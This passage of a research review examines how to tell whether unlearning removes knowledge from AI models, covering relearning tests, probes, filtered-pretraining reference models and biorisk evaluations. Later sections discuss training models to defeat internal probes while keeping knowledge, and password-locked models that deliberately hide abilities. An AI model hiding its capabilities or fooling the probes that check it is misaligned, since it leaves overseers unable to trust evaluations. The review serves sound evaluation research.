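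On TOFU, K-FADE's answers were statistically hard to distinguish from those of a model trained without the forgotten authors. But McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned only the WMDP models. Fine-tuning the TOFU models and their retrained counterpart in the same way would have shown whether they were similar in more than their outputs.

### Watching an erasure reverse

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, ran relearning tests on networks small enough that a researcher can see what a network has learned by looking at its weights. Each network has two layers and learns to tell whether an input satisfies a logical formula. In a typical case, the formula has four clauses of four variables each, and the input satisfies it if all four variables in any clause are true. Each clause leaves a visible pattern in the first layer's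 weights, so a researcher can check whether that pattern is still there.

Kodama and colleagues erased one clause in three ways. Gradient ascent works as it does in language models. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original using only data without the clause. The table gives the median number of passes through the training data before the network again recognised the clause 80% of the time, with a limit of 60 passes.

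| Erasure method | Training on the erased clause | Training on other clauses only | The clause's pattern after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37, but 54% of runs did not recover | Almost unchanged |
| Task vector | 10 | 14, but 17% of runs did not recover | Almost unchanged |
| Distillation | 17 | No run recovered | Unlike the original |

Training on other clauses restored the erased clause only where its pattern had survived. In this setting, inspecting the weights confirms the relearning argument.

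To find out how the clause returned, Kodama and colleagues measured how much of the weight change during recovery lay along the same line as the change during erasure. In task-vector networks trained on other clauses, the share was between 0.96 and 1.00. For a clause with four variables, random movement would give about 0.42 on average. They conclude that unrelated training tends to reverse the erasure, and that recovery isn't just random drift.

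However, the measure ignores direction, so further erasure along the same line would score as highly as a reversal. The variables in a clause also play the same role, so many kinds of training might raise or lower their weights together. The changes would then fall on the same line even if the training did not reverse the erasure. The return of the clause is stronger evidence of a reversal than the measure is. Whether language models recover in the same way is still unknown.

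### Reviving knowledge or teaching it

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that fine-tuning may teach a model new knowledge, which the evaluator then mistakes for knowledge the model failed to forget. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 fictitious authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it could not have known these authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly.

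The model can't have recovered knowledge of people it had never been trained on. It presumably learned patterns that the questions share, such as what a correct answer tends to look like. The same training could raise the score of an unlearned model that had lost every fact.

Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about optimised prompts. Łucki and colleagues had found a prefix of about 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's score on WMDP biology to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a prefix can hold about 1,500 bits, while the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions take up about 1,430, so the prefix could in principle contain those answers. But Łucki and colleagues optimised it on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The estimate does not explain how the answers to more than a thousand other questions could have got into the prefix.

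Feng and colleagues propose that future evaluations add as little information to the model as possible, ideally within a stated limit. They also propose that evaluations cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing as well as multiple choice. Both would help, but even with a low limit, it would be unclear how much of a given improvement came from the training data.

A more direct way to answer this objection is to give the same fine-tuning to a reference model that never had the knowledge. If the score on held-out questions rises by 15 points in both models, the rise is not evidence of retained knowledge. If it rises by 45 points in the unlearned model and 15 in the reference model, learning from the fine-tuning data does not explain about 30 of the 45 points. Deeb and Roger use this kind of control for the invented birthdays. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026)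 builds the comparison into its score for knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as relations between vectors. It also describes work on image models in which training on the retain set restored accuracy on forgotten data for most unlearning methods but not in a retrained model.

The comparison is useful even when the training data contain the forgotten facts. Any working model can eventually learn them, so the evidence lies in how long it takes. Let $t$ be the number of training steps a model needs to reach a chosen score. The unlearned model's head start is

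$$s=1-\frac{t_{\text{unlearned}}}{t_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the unlearned model needs 20 steps and the reference needs 200, the head start is 0.9, and most of what the reference had to learn was probably already in the unlearned model. Removal would produce a head start near zero. Without a reference, we couldn't tell whether 20 steps was fast or slow. Deeb and Roger avoided using relearning time as a measure because it had no reliable baseline.

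The small networks give a rough example. Kodama and colleagues trained the distilled student only on data without the erased clause, so it comes close to a reference, although they don't use it as one. The student needed 17 passes to learn the clause, while the networks needed 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after the task-vector method, so their head starts are 0.59 and 0.41. However, the student never learned the clause when it trained on all the clauses together, so it may be slow at learning any new clause.

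The reference model must match the unlearned model in size, general ability and training procedure, or the comparison will also measure those differences. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with an artificial grammar, networks took longer to recover some suppressed rules than a new network took to learn them. Faster recovery than the reference is therefore good evidence that a model kept the knowledge, but slow recovery is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

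### When a higher score is not a real recovery

An unlearned model's score can also rise because fine-tuning has repaired general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that gradient ascent had damaged a version of Zephyr-7B so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Fine-tuning raised its score on questions about the target knowledge by 17 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 55%. A model that has regained general abilities will do better on most tests, so the 17-point gain isn't evidence that the target knowledge had survived.

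Training on arithmetic is a useful check because it can't teach biology. Fine-tuning six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K's math problems raised all six scores on WMDP biology, where the original model scores 73.2%. The RMU version's score rose from 28.1% to 69.5% while its MMLU score fell by 3.3 points, so general repair can't explain its recovery. The GradDiff version's score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, much like the repair in Zephyr. The gains in the other five versions are harder to explain as repair, though they range from 5 to 41 points.

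Even these gains may overstate how much useful knowledge returned. The NPO version improved by more than 22 points but still wrote incoherent text. For two RMU-based versions, a check covered the written reasoning on questions whose answers changed after an edit to the hidden states, not after fine-tuning. The reasoning supported the correct option in only 40% of cases for one version and 47% for the other. In the rest, it was unrelated to the chosen option, contradicted it, or made no sense. A smaller check after arithmetic training found a similar pattern, but the person judging the answers knew which model had written each one.

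On questions that the same two models had answered correctly all along, the reasoning was genuine in only 63% and 60% of cases, so much of the poor reasoning comes from the damage that unlearning did. These percentages, rather than 100%, are the baseline for the figures of 40% and 47%.

Feng and colleagues also found that the results depended on how the model answers. After fine-tuning, unlearned models tended to regain their original score on WMDP biology when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The recovery was much weaker when the evaluator used the probabilities of the answers' full wording, especially for NPO. With the optimised prefix, the model scored 53.9% on letters but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

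A large gain in multiple-choice accuracy after training that couldn't have taught the answers shows that the weights still held information about them. It doesn't show that the model could explain a hazardous procedure. An evaluator checking whether the knowledge was removed can count the gain as a failure of unlearning, but one assessing immediate danger also needs to read what the model writes.

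### When nothing comes back

If fine-tuning fails to restore the knowledge, the evaluator may not have trained long enough or with suitable data. Deeb and Roger tried their test on RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective. They searched a wider range of training settings than they had for the other methods, and after fine-tuning, the model did as well on the held-out questions as the original model. A narrower search might have led them to conclude that RepNoise worked.

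The test can also miss knowledge that remains in the model, because retraining on some facts reveals others only if the same mechanism suppresses them. Deeb and Roger accept that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case their test might find nothing. The test also doesn't suit broad skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

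A severely damaged model may be unable to recover. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that unlearning had ruined gained at most 1.2 points after fine-tuning on questions about the knowledge they were meant to forget. Their general ability stayed low too, so their poor scores can't show that the specific knowledge was gone.

Recovery grows as fine-tuning proceeds, so evaluators report the highest recovery they find across training steps and learning rates, as *When Forgotten Facts Return* notes. They need to run the same search on the reference model. Otherwise, they would compare the unlearned model's best run with an ordinary run of the reference model and wrongly conclude that the unlearned model had retained knowledge.

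The small networks show how easily a search can miss knowledge that is present. More than half of the gradient-ascent runs trained only on other clauses hadn't recovered the erased clause after 60 passes through the data, although its pattern was still almost intact in the weights. Training on the erased clause restored all of those networks, usually within about ten passes.

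## Training a model to pass the internal test

Fine-tuning can restore knowledge to a model in which a probe found nothing. The probe could still be useful if knowledge is harder to restore in models where it finds nothing than in models where it finds something. Comparing existing unlearned models can't show whether this is true, because their methods differ in many ways at once. A more direct experiment is to make the internal test part of the training objective and then measure whether the knowledge has become harder to restore. If finding nothing is a sign of forgetting, training a model until the probe finds nothing should cause forgetting. If the knowledge returns as easily as before, the model has learned to pass the test while keeping the knowledge.

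### Training against a decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues tried this with the kind of decoder they had used as a probe. Their method, PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a decoder at each of four layers learns to predict the forget text, token by token, from the model's hidden states. In the outer loop, the model changes so that even the best decoders predict badly:

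$$\min_{\theta}\left[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{k}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\right],\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\phi}\mathcal{L}_p(\theta,\phi)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\phi$ for the decoders'. $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the decoders' prediction loss, summed over $k$ layers. $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss on the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the loss terms, and the minus sign makes the model's total loss lower when the decoders fail.

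The decoders have to keep training because the model can make a fixed decoder fail without removing the information it reads. In the earlier example, a hidden state is (10, 0.1) for "yes" and (10, −0.1) for "no". If the model flips the sign of the second coordinate everywhere, a fixed decoder gets every answer wrong, but a retrained one recovers at once, so the flip doesn't increase the best possible decoder's loss. That loss also has a ceiling, since a decoder with all its weights at zero gives every token the same probability. For Llama-2-7B, with 32,000 tokens, the ceiling is about 10.4 per token. PARS added about two hours to NPO runs that took one or two, so the model probably trains against decoders that are only roughly the best.

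A more basic problem is that the decoders have to predict all of the forget text, including common words and stock phrases, many of which a model could predict without having seen the articles. The objective therefore rewards hidden states that are less informative than those of a model never trained on the articles.

Two results suggest that this happened. When the question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party, a decoder at layer 28 of the PARS model answered "2 Silicon Valley techies", which is not a year. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues also ran a membership test, which measures how many standard deviations each token's log-probability lies from the average over the vocabulary, then averages the lowest 40%. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearning methods between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. They count a lower score as better unlearning. But a model that had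 never been trained on the TOFU biographies would be unlikely to give them such low probabilities, and anyone who could see the model's probabilities could use such extreme scores to identify the forget set.

### What came back after PARS

The relearning test is more informative, because PARS did not train against it. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. These are the MUSE results for Llama-2-7B, before and after fine-tuning:

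| Method | Verbatim recall | Knowledge score | Knowledge score, retain set (before fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 | 55.2 |
| GradDiff | 22.5, then 73.2 | 53.4, then 57.1 | 42.0 |
| SimNPO | 13.9, then 78.9 | 47.1, then 52.7 | 40.3 |
| NPO | 0.3, then 41.5 | 41.3, then 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SAM | 0.0, then 41.3 | 42.3, then 50.1 | 42.6 |
| SURE | 0.0, then 39.5 | 38.7, then 49.5 | 40.7 |
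| PARS | 0.9, then 26.8 | 40.1, then 45.3 | 41.7 |

PARS is NPO with the decoder term added, so the difference between those two rows is the best estimate of the term's effect. After fine-tuning, verbatim recall was 15 points lower with PARS than with NPO, and the knowledge score was about 5 points lower, with almost no loss on the retain set. SAM, which was designed to resist relearning, did no better than NPO. So training against an internal probe helped more here than training directly for resistance to relearning.

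PARS improves on SAM by less than the paper's summary suggests. Reisizadeh and colleagues say that PARS cut verbatim recall after relearning by 61% relative to SAM, and the knowledge score by 19%. In their table, verbatim recall falls from 41.3 to 26.8 (35%) and the knowledge score from 50.1 to 45.3 (just under 10%). A 61% cut would require a SAM score of about 69, and no method in the table has that score.

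On TOFU, PARS lost its advantage over NPO after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, 13.0% of the PARS model's answers implied the true one, compared with 18.6% for NPO. After 75 steps, both were at 20.4%, compared with 26.7% for the original model. Here too the summary overstates the result. It describes the forgetting as "perfect" and claims an 82.7% cut in what leaks over 64 sampled answers, but the table shows a fall from 84.3 to 73.7, or about 13%.

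It is also hard to tell how much of the recovery came from surviving knowledge. GradDiff and SimNPO ended with higher verbatim recall than the original model, so the fine-tuning must have taught them some of the text. PARS may have left less knowledge behind, or it may have made the model slower to learn these articles. Fine-tuning MUSE's retrained model for the same 75 steps would help distinguish these explanations. If that model reached a score of 40 despite starting without the knowledge, the 26.8 for PARS would suggest that PARS had slowed learning.

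On this evidence, training against the decoders added some resistance on one benchmark and none on the other. It apparently did not remove the knowledge, and the size of the gain is uncertain because each method has only one score.

### Erasing the sign that a text is memorised

PARS attacks a probe that detects content. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) attack one that detects whether a model has memorised a text at all. They take several passages that a model can recite, such as software licences, hold one out, and train a linear probe to tell the others from text the model has not memorised. If the probe also classifies the held-out passage as memorised, the memorised passages must share some feature. In Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, the probe's accuracy exceeded a baseline by 0.19 to 0.32 on average.

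Their method, PGA, fits such a probe at each layer and takes its direction $\hat w_d$, the only direction in which the probe can see a difference. It then trains the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\sum_{d}\sum_{i}\Big(\hat w_d\cdot\big[h_d(s_i)-h_d(c_i)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the opening of a memorised passage, $c_i$ is the opening of a clean one, and $h_d$ is the hidden state at layer $d$. The first term preserves ordinary language modelling. The second pulls the two hidden states together, but only along the probe's direction, so it constrains one number per layer and leaves thousands of others free. PGA refits the probe at intervals during training.

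Even if the training fully succeeded, a model could lose the feature that marks a licence as memorised and still recite the licence. This is roughly what happened in GPT-2 Medium, where a variant of PGA cut the probe's accuracy at one layer from 100% to 6% but reduced recall by only 0.13 nats. If that figure is per token, like the paper's other recall figures, the model still gave memorised tokens about 88% of their earlier probability.

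Rupa and Andy got a similar result with a simpler intervention on Pythia-70M, deleting the probe's direction from the hidden states at layer 4 without training. The probe's advantage over the baseline fell from +0.44 to −0.19 at that layer but had fully returned by layer 6. Each memorised token kept at least 83% of its probability. The model evidently doesn't depend on this direction to recite the text, and later layers can rebuild the feature from what remains.

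### What an accuracy below chance means

An accuracy of 6% on a two-way choice looks like extreme erasure. Rupa and Andy at first presented such scores as a stronger erasure than bringing the probe to 50%, but a later version of the paper corrects this. A probe that is wrong 94% of the time becomes right 94% of the time if someone reverses its answers. The later version therefore also reports the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy:

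| Model | Probe accuracy after PGA | With the answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer test network | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium (variant) | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.7% | 58.3% |

On this reading, PGA reversed the signal in the three smaller models and left most of it in place.

Holding out one passage at a time may also cause the reversal. Suppose PGA has brought the average difference between memorised and clean text to zero, and three memorised passages now differ from clean text by +2, −1 and −1 along some direction. When the first is held out, the other two average −1, so the probe learns that memorised text lies on the negative side and misclassifies the first. When either of the others is held out, the remaining two average +0.5, and the probe is wrong again. It scores 0% even though the passages no longer share any difference from clean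 text, and reversing its predictions would not help classify a fourth passage. PGA appears to train on the same passages that the probe is later tested on, so this could explain part of the result. Testing the aligned model on memorised passages that PGA had never used would show whether it does.

Under either explanation, a score far below 50% is no better than one near 50%. The four-layer network can be compared with a reference network of the same design, which was trained on the same openings but with a new random continuation each time, so it never had a fixed text to memorise. At the deepest layer, the probe scored 53.3% on the reference network and 18.9% on the four-layer network after PGA, so the aligned network passes the probe with a score that a network without the memory would not produce.

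### The edit that relearning reversed

The paper's relearning result comes from the same four-layer network, which has about 810,000 parameters, but concerns a different edit. To suppress a memorised launch code, Rupa and Andy changed weights in the attention head that contributed most to producing it. The probability of the code fell from 1 to 0.0001, but a probe still distinguished the code from a decoy with 100% accuracy.

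Rupa and Andy then fine-tuned the network on the secret and counted the steps until the network gave it a probability above 90%. This took one step after the edit to the attention head and two or three after edits elsewhere. They conclude that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. That is probably right, although they don't report how many steps a network without the secret would need. The differences between the edits mean little, because the unedited network, which already knew the secret, took two steps.

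By contrast, during 50 steps of fine-tuning on background text without the secret, the probability of the code stayed below 0.3% in the edited network and below 1.6% in a network that started from random weights. On this test alone, the edited network would have appeared to contain no more knowledge of the code than the new one.

The perfect probe score is weaker evidence than it seems because the secret and the decoy end in different digits. Any network that processes the digits gives the secret and the decoy different hidden states, even if it has memorised neither. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that a probe trained on a single secret reaches 100% by construction, which is why they hold out whole passages in their main experiments.

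All of these relearning results concern edits that suppress behaviour. Rupa and Andy did not run the same test on PGA, the edit that targets the probe. Their paper therefore shows that suppression is easy to reverse when the probe's reading does not change, but leaves open whether changing that reading would have made the secret harder to restore.

### Tying the classifier to the hidden states

In image classifiers, unlearning can bring accuracy on a class to zero by turning that class's weight vector away from the hidden states of its images. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing each class's weight vector with the average hidden state of the class, $w_k=\mu_k$, and updating the averages during unlearning. Because the vector then moves with the hidden states, the network can lower the class's score only by changing those states.

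They added this constraint to five existing methods. One of them, UNSIR, trains the network on noise designed to damage its handling of the forgotten class and then repairs the network with the retain set. The table shows accuracy on one forgotten class of CIFAR-10, first without the constraint and then with it.

| Method | Network's own accuracy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.0%, then 80.7% | 92.5%, then 85.7% |
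| SalUn | 0.0%, then 78.1% | 92.6%, then 84.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0%, then 54.5% | 67.1%, then 68.0% |
| SCRUB | 0.0%, then 33.8% | 74.8%, then 60.7% |
| UNSIR | 0.5%, then 12.9% | 85.3%, then 31.2% |

The constraint usually made the forgotten class harder to read from the hidden states, lowering probe accuracy in 28 of 30 comparisons across three image collections, with one or several classes forgotten. But the constrained networks no longer passed the ordinary test. With random labels, the constrained network still named the forgotten class correctly four times out of five. Most methods could not reproduce the earlier zeros once the last layer had to follow the hidden states, which supports the view that those zeros came largely from that layer.

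Gao and colleagues say that their constrained methods consistently achieve lower probe accuracy than a network never trained on the forgotten classes, but this is not true in 11 of the 30 cases in their table. On CIFAR-10, for example, the never-trained network scores 77.4%, and the constrained versions of random labels and SalUn score higher. UNSIR scores 31.2%, far below the never-trained network, which suggests that UNSIR has removed general features too.

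A linear probe is a small relearning test in which only the last layer can change, so the lower scores show that the class is harder to restore by retraining that layer. The main experiments do not include fine-tuning the whole network, where the earlier layers could rebuild the lost features. Gao and colleagues reject relearning time as a measure because performance on forgotten data is so easy to retrieve, but a developer worried about published weights needs to know how easy it is.

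### Keeping a test out of training

A measure that tracks forgetting in ordinary models can stop doing so once someone trains a model to score well on it. Training favours any change that improves the score, and erasing the knowledge is often harder than moving it where the measure doesn't detect it. In an extreme case, Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce almost any CKA pattern without affecting their accuracy.

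It is especially easy to train a model to pass the test that compares hazardous with benign inputs. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe an existing method, PRISM, that trains a probe to separate harmful from safe hidden states and then pushes the harmful ones to the safe side. They object that this satisfies the probe without identifying and removing the sensitive information. The objection is sound, and a weaker form of it applies to PARS, which trains against a richer but still linear probe at four chosen layers. The decoder failed on the stag-party question at layer 28, which is one of those four, so the failure shows little more than that training worked at a layer it targeted.

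An evaluator can partly restore the test's independence by using probes that the developer did not use. These should differ in kind from the developer's probes, not only in their random starting weights. PGA withstood six variants of its own probe, including small nonlinear ones. Rupa and Andy also considered a fresh probe fitted to the hidden states that PGA had changed, and extended the method to defeat it at the layers that matter for memorisation. This made the fresh probe part of the procedure, so its failure is not an independent check. For PARS, a suitable check would be a nonlinear decoder at layers well below 24, the lowest layer that training targeted on MUSE. A neighbouring layer such as 27 would be a weak check, because each layer only adds to the hidden state it receives.

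Relearning data need the same separation. If a developer uses relearning scores to choose $\beta$ or the learning rate, the relearning test becomes part of training and its result will be too favourable. The evaluator should then fine-tune on facts that were not used in those choices and test on a third set, as Deeb and Roger did with their held-out facts. A developer who does not know which facts the evaluator will use has little chance of hiding only those.

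## Models known never to have learned, and models known to hide

A test that was not used in training can still mislead if nobody knows what result it gives for a model that lacks the knowledge. Evaluators can find out by running it on models whose history they know. Some researchers have trained models from scratch on data that leaves out a subject, so these models never learned it. Others have trained models to hide an ability unless given a password, so these models are known to still have it. A good test of forgetting should give different results for the two groups. If it gives the same result for both, that result can't show whether an unlearned model lacks the knowledge or is hiding it.

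### Language models that never read the material

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are the closest thing to models never trained on the material WMDP tests. A language model extracted the filter's key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, so the filtered models are probably weakest on the topics the benchmark covers.

O'Brien and colleagues also made a suppressed counterpart by applying circuit breaking to the model they had trained on unfiltered text. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its hidden states for hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones, while those for benign text stay the same. If the training succeeds, the hidden states for hazardous text before and after have a cosine similarity of 0, which could easily be mistaken for thorough forgetting. The original, suppressed and never-trained models have the same size and design,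 so their results can be compared directly.

On multiple-choice questions, the circuit-broken model scored lower than the filtered one. An evaluator with only these scores would have concluded that the circuit-broken model knew less, even though it had the knowledge and the filtered model did not. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, the circuit-broken model scored slightly higher.

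Fine-tuning separated the filtered models from the circuit-broken ones much more clearly. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned on the forget set for two passes, a total of 305 million tokens or about 10,000 steps. They report that filtering resisted this more than ten times as well as the best methods applied after training. If the suppressed model needs less than a tenth as many steps as the filtered one, its head start is above 0.9 by the formula given earlier.

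Researchers differ on how impressive 10,000 steps is. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 10,000 steps as the most needed to restore the lost performance, and estimate that this would cost under $100 for anyone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little, but expect the attacker to have more trouble getting good training data.

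The filtered models also produced false alarms. In one attack, O'Brien and colleagues optimised small disturbances to the hidden states until a model answered 32 questions correctly. The same disturbances then raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores on other questions, but did not work when the models couldn't see the options. In another experiment, they trained models on biology texts written to be false. This often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false texts shouldn't teach right answers and the models had never learned those answers before.

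O'Brien and colleagues suspect that in both cases the models learned to exploit the way the questions are written. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and the unfiltered model reached only about 50%. The researchers had already dropped the questions that other language models could guess from the options alone, but the disturbances still raised scores. A rise in an unlearned model's score is therefore hard to interpret unless a filtered model has had the same treatment.

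One of their tests needs no fine-tuning. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, had a language model write a question about each, and asked the questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking tended to fail even though the answer was in the prompt. A reader can find an answer in a passage without already knowing the subject, so this failure suggests damage to how the model processes the topic. The test is a simple way to show that an unlearned model differs from one that never learned. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model that suppresses only its own recall might pass too.

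### An unfiltered counterpart at every size

O'Brien and colleagues worked at a single model size, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. A protein language model takes as input a protein written as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to predict letters hidden during training.

Maiwald and colleagues defined six nested sets of proteins to leave out of the training data. Tier 0, the broadest, covers all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. Tier 1 covers only viral proteins, tier 2 only those of viruses that infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and tier 3 only those of viruses that infect people. Tier 4 narrows this to recognised pathogens of concern, and tier 5 to influenza A. The researchers trained filtered models for tiers 0 to 3, but only for tiers 0 and 1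 at the largest model size. They also trained an unfiltered model of each size for comparison.

A filtered model counts as recovered when fine-tuning on the missing proteins brings it level with the unfiltered model of the same size. Maiwald and colleagues checked only every few hundred steps, so they give the computation needed as a range. The unit is the exaFLOP, or $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. These are the results for tier 0:

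| Parameters | Predicting hidden letters in viral proteins | Predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery in the table would cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing. All the models caught up within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion they had trained on, even though they had never been trained on the proteins. They had presumably learned enough about proteins in general to adapt quickly, since filtering hardly changed their performance on non-viral ones. An evaluator who saw an unlearned model recover with so little training might well call it suppression, so no fixed number of steps or dollars can separate removal from suppression.

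The reference model also has to match the unlearned model in size. Between the smallest and the largest model, the unfiltered version's score for predicting viral mutations (a rank correlation with laboratory measurements) rose by 0.196, while the tier 1 version's rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two versions improved almost equally. Larger models therefore lost more through filtering. They also learned faster per fine-tuning step, but not by enough to make up for the larger gap. An unlearned model would therefore look slow to relearn compared with a smaller reference, and fast compared with a larger one.

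Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded. The filtered tier 0 model's correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, an increase equal to 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. In an unlearned model, this rise would have looked like knowledge coming back. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and remained 0.091 ahead. The figures imply an original gap of about 0.116, so the gap shrank by only about a fifth. The correct comparison for an unlearned model is with the original model after the same fine-tuning, which is how Deeb and Roger calculated their recovery rate.

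The recovered and unfiltered models might still differ despite their equal scores. To check, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned both again on measurements from viral and non-viral proteins together. The two performed similarly at every step and finished within 0.001 of each other on the viral measurements, while a filtered model that had not recovered finished 0.063 behind. In this experiment, a model that acquired the missing ability late became very hard to tell from one that had it from the start.

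These results come from a single training run per model, and all the models share one design. Maiwald and colleagues trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the models they were imitating. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so fully trained models might be harder to restore.

### What a probe found in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a published model of DNA and RNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with cell nuclei, including people, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that exclusion worked in the seven-billion-parameter version.

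Wei and colleagues had 369 genomes of one virus, each with a laboratory measurement of its virulence. They trained a linear probe on Evo 2's hidden states for 37 genomes and tested it on the other 332. At the best layer, the correlation between predicted and measured virulence was 0.46. As a control, they repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1-8B, a model of ordinary text with the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size. Evo 2's correlation was 77% higher, so Llama's best was about 0.26.

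They then fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes of the same virus. Within 100 steps it predicted such sequences much better, but the probe's best correlation rose by only about 5%, to roughly 0.48. The standard error of a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ examples is approximately

$$\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{1-0.46^2}{\sqrt{332}}\approx 0.04$$

so the gain is too small to mean much.

Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge in pretraining despite the filter. The evidence fits at least as well with another explanation, in which Evo 2 learned general features of genomes from the organisms its developers kept in the training data, and the probe learned from its 37 labelled examples how to combine those features into a prediction. In that case, the hazardous information would have come from the labels, and Evo 2 would have provided only a useful representation of the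 genomes.

The Llama control shows that the probe doesn't work equally well on any large model, but the probe could still be relying on general knowledge of genomes, which Llama also lacks. The probe could also do well by recognising families of strains if members of one family appear in both the training and test data, because strains with nearly the same genome often have similar virulence. Wei and colleagues answer a similar objection by noting that they predict a continuous quantity from whole genomes, but relatedness can inflate that kind of prediction as well. Keeping whole families out of the probe's training data and testing on them would show how much of the 0.46 depends on relatedness.

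The fine-tuning result suggests that the probe relied on general features. If it had relied on familiarity with this virus, fine-tuning should have improved its performance, but it barely did. However, the fine-tuning data contained no measurements of virulence, so the probe might have performed about the same under either explanation.

Results were similar for predicting the effects of mutations. Evo 2's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory results, rising to 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. A probe trained on 5,600 labelled mutations already reached 0.159 on the original model and hardly improved after fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues point out that the probe's score is close to that of ESM 2, an unfiltered protein model. But ESM 2 made its predictions without a probe or labelled examples, so the comparison favours Evo 2.

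The study lacks an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models, but on a different and less hazardous property, which parts of a folded protein touch each other. They froze the models and trained linear probes on them. At 150 million parameters and above, leaving all viral proteins out of the model's training data lowered the probe's precision on those proteins by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. So a probe can work almost as well on a model that never saw the material. Results from image classifiers are mixed. Gao and colleagues could still recognise a class from the hidden states of networks that had never seen it, whereas Yong and colleagues report that the missing class was no longer linearly separable in theirs.

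*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that high probe accuracy doesn't prove that a model organises its inputs by the property in question, because a rich enough set of features can support probes for many properties. For Evo 2, general features are the simpler explanation, though tests on an unfiltered version or one with random weights could overturn it. The difference matters less if the concern is misuse, because an attacker with 37 labelled genomes gets the same prediction whichever explanation is correct.

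Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Evo 2 on all the species in a group of related viruses except one, then tested it on the missing species. Within 50 steps, it predicted that species as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. When they held out a whole genus, the next larger grouping, it improved much more slowly, and in one of two cases it had not improved significantly after 2,000 steps. In a relearning test, a model can therefore appear to recover held-out material that it never learned if the fine-tuning data are similar enough. Deeb and Roger reduced this risk by choosing nearly independent facts.

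### Models that hide an ability behind a password

Models known to hide an ability provide the opposite check, because a test should find the ability in them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For example, a programming model with seven billion parameters imitated the poor code of a model with one billion. Anyone with the password can confirm that the ability is still there.

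They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. A model can't learn to program from one example, so the fine-tuning must have unlocked an ability it already had.

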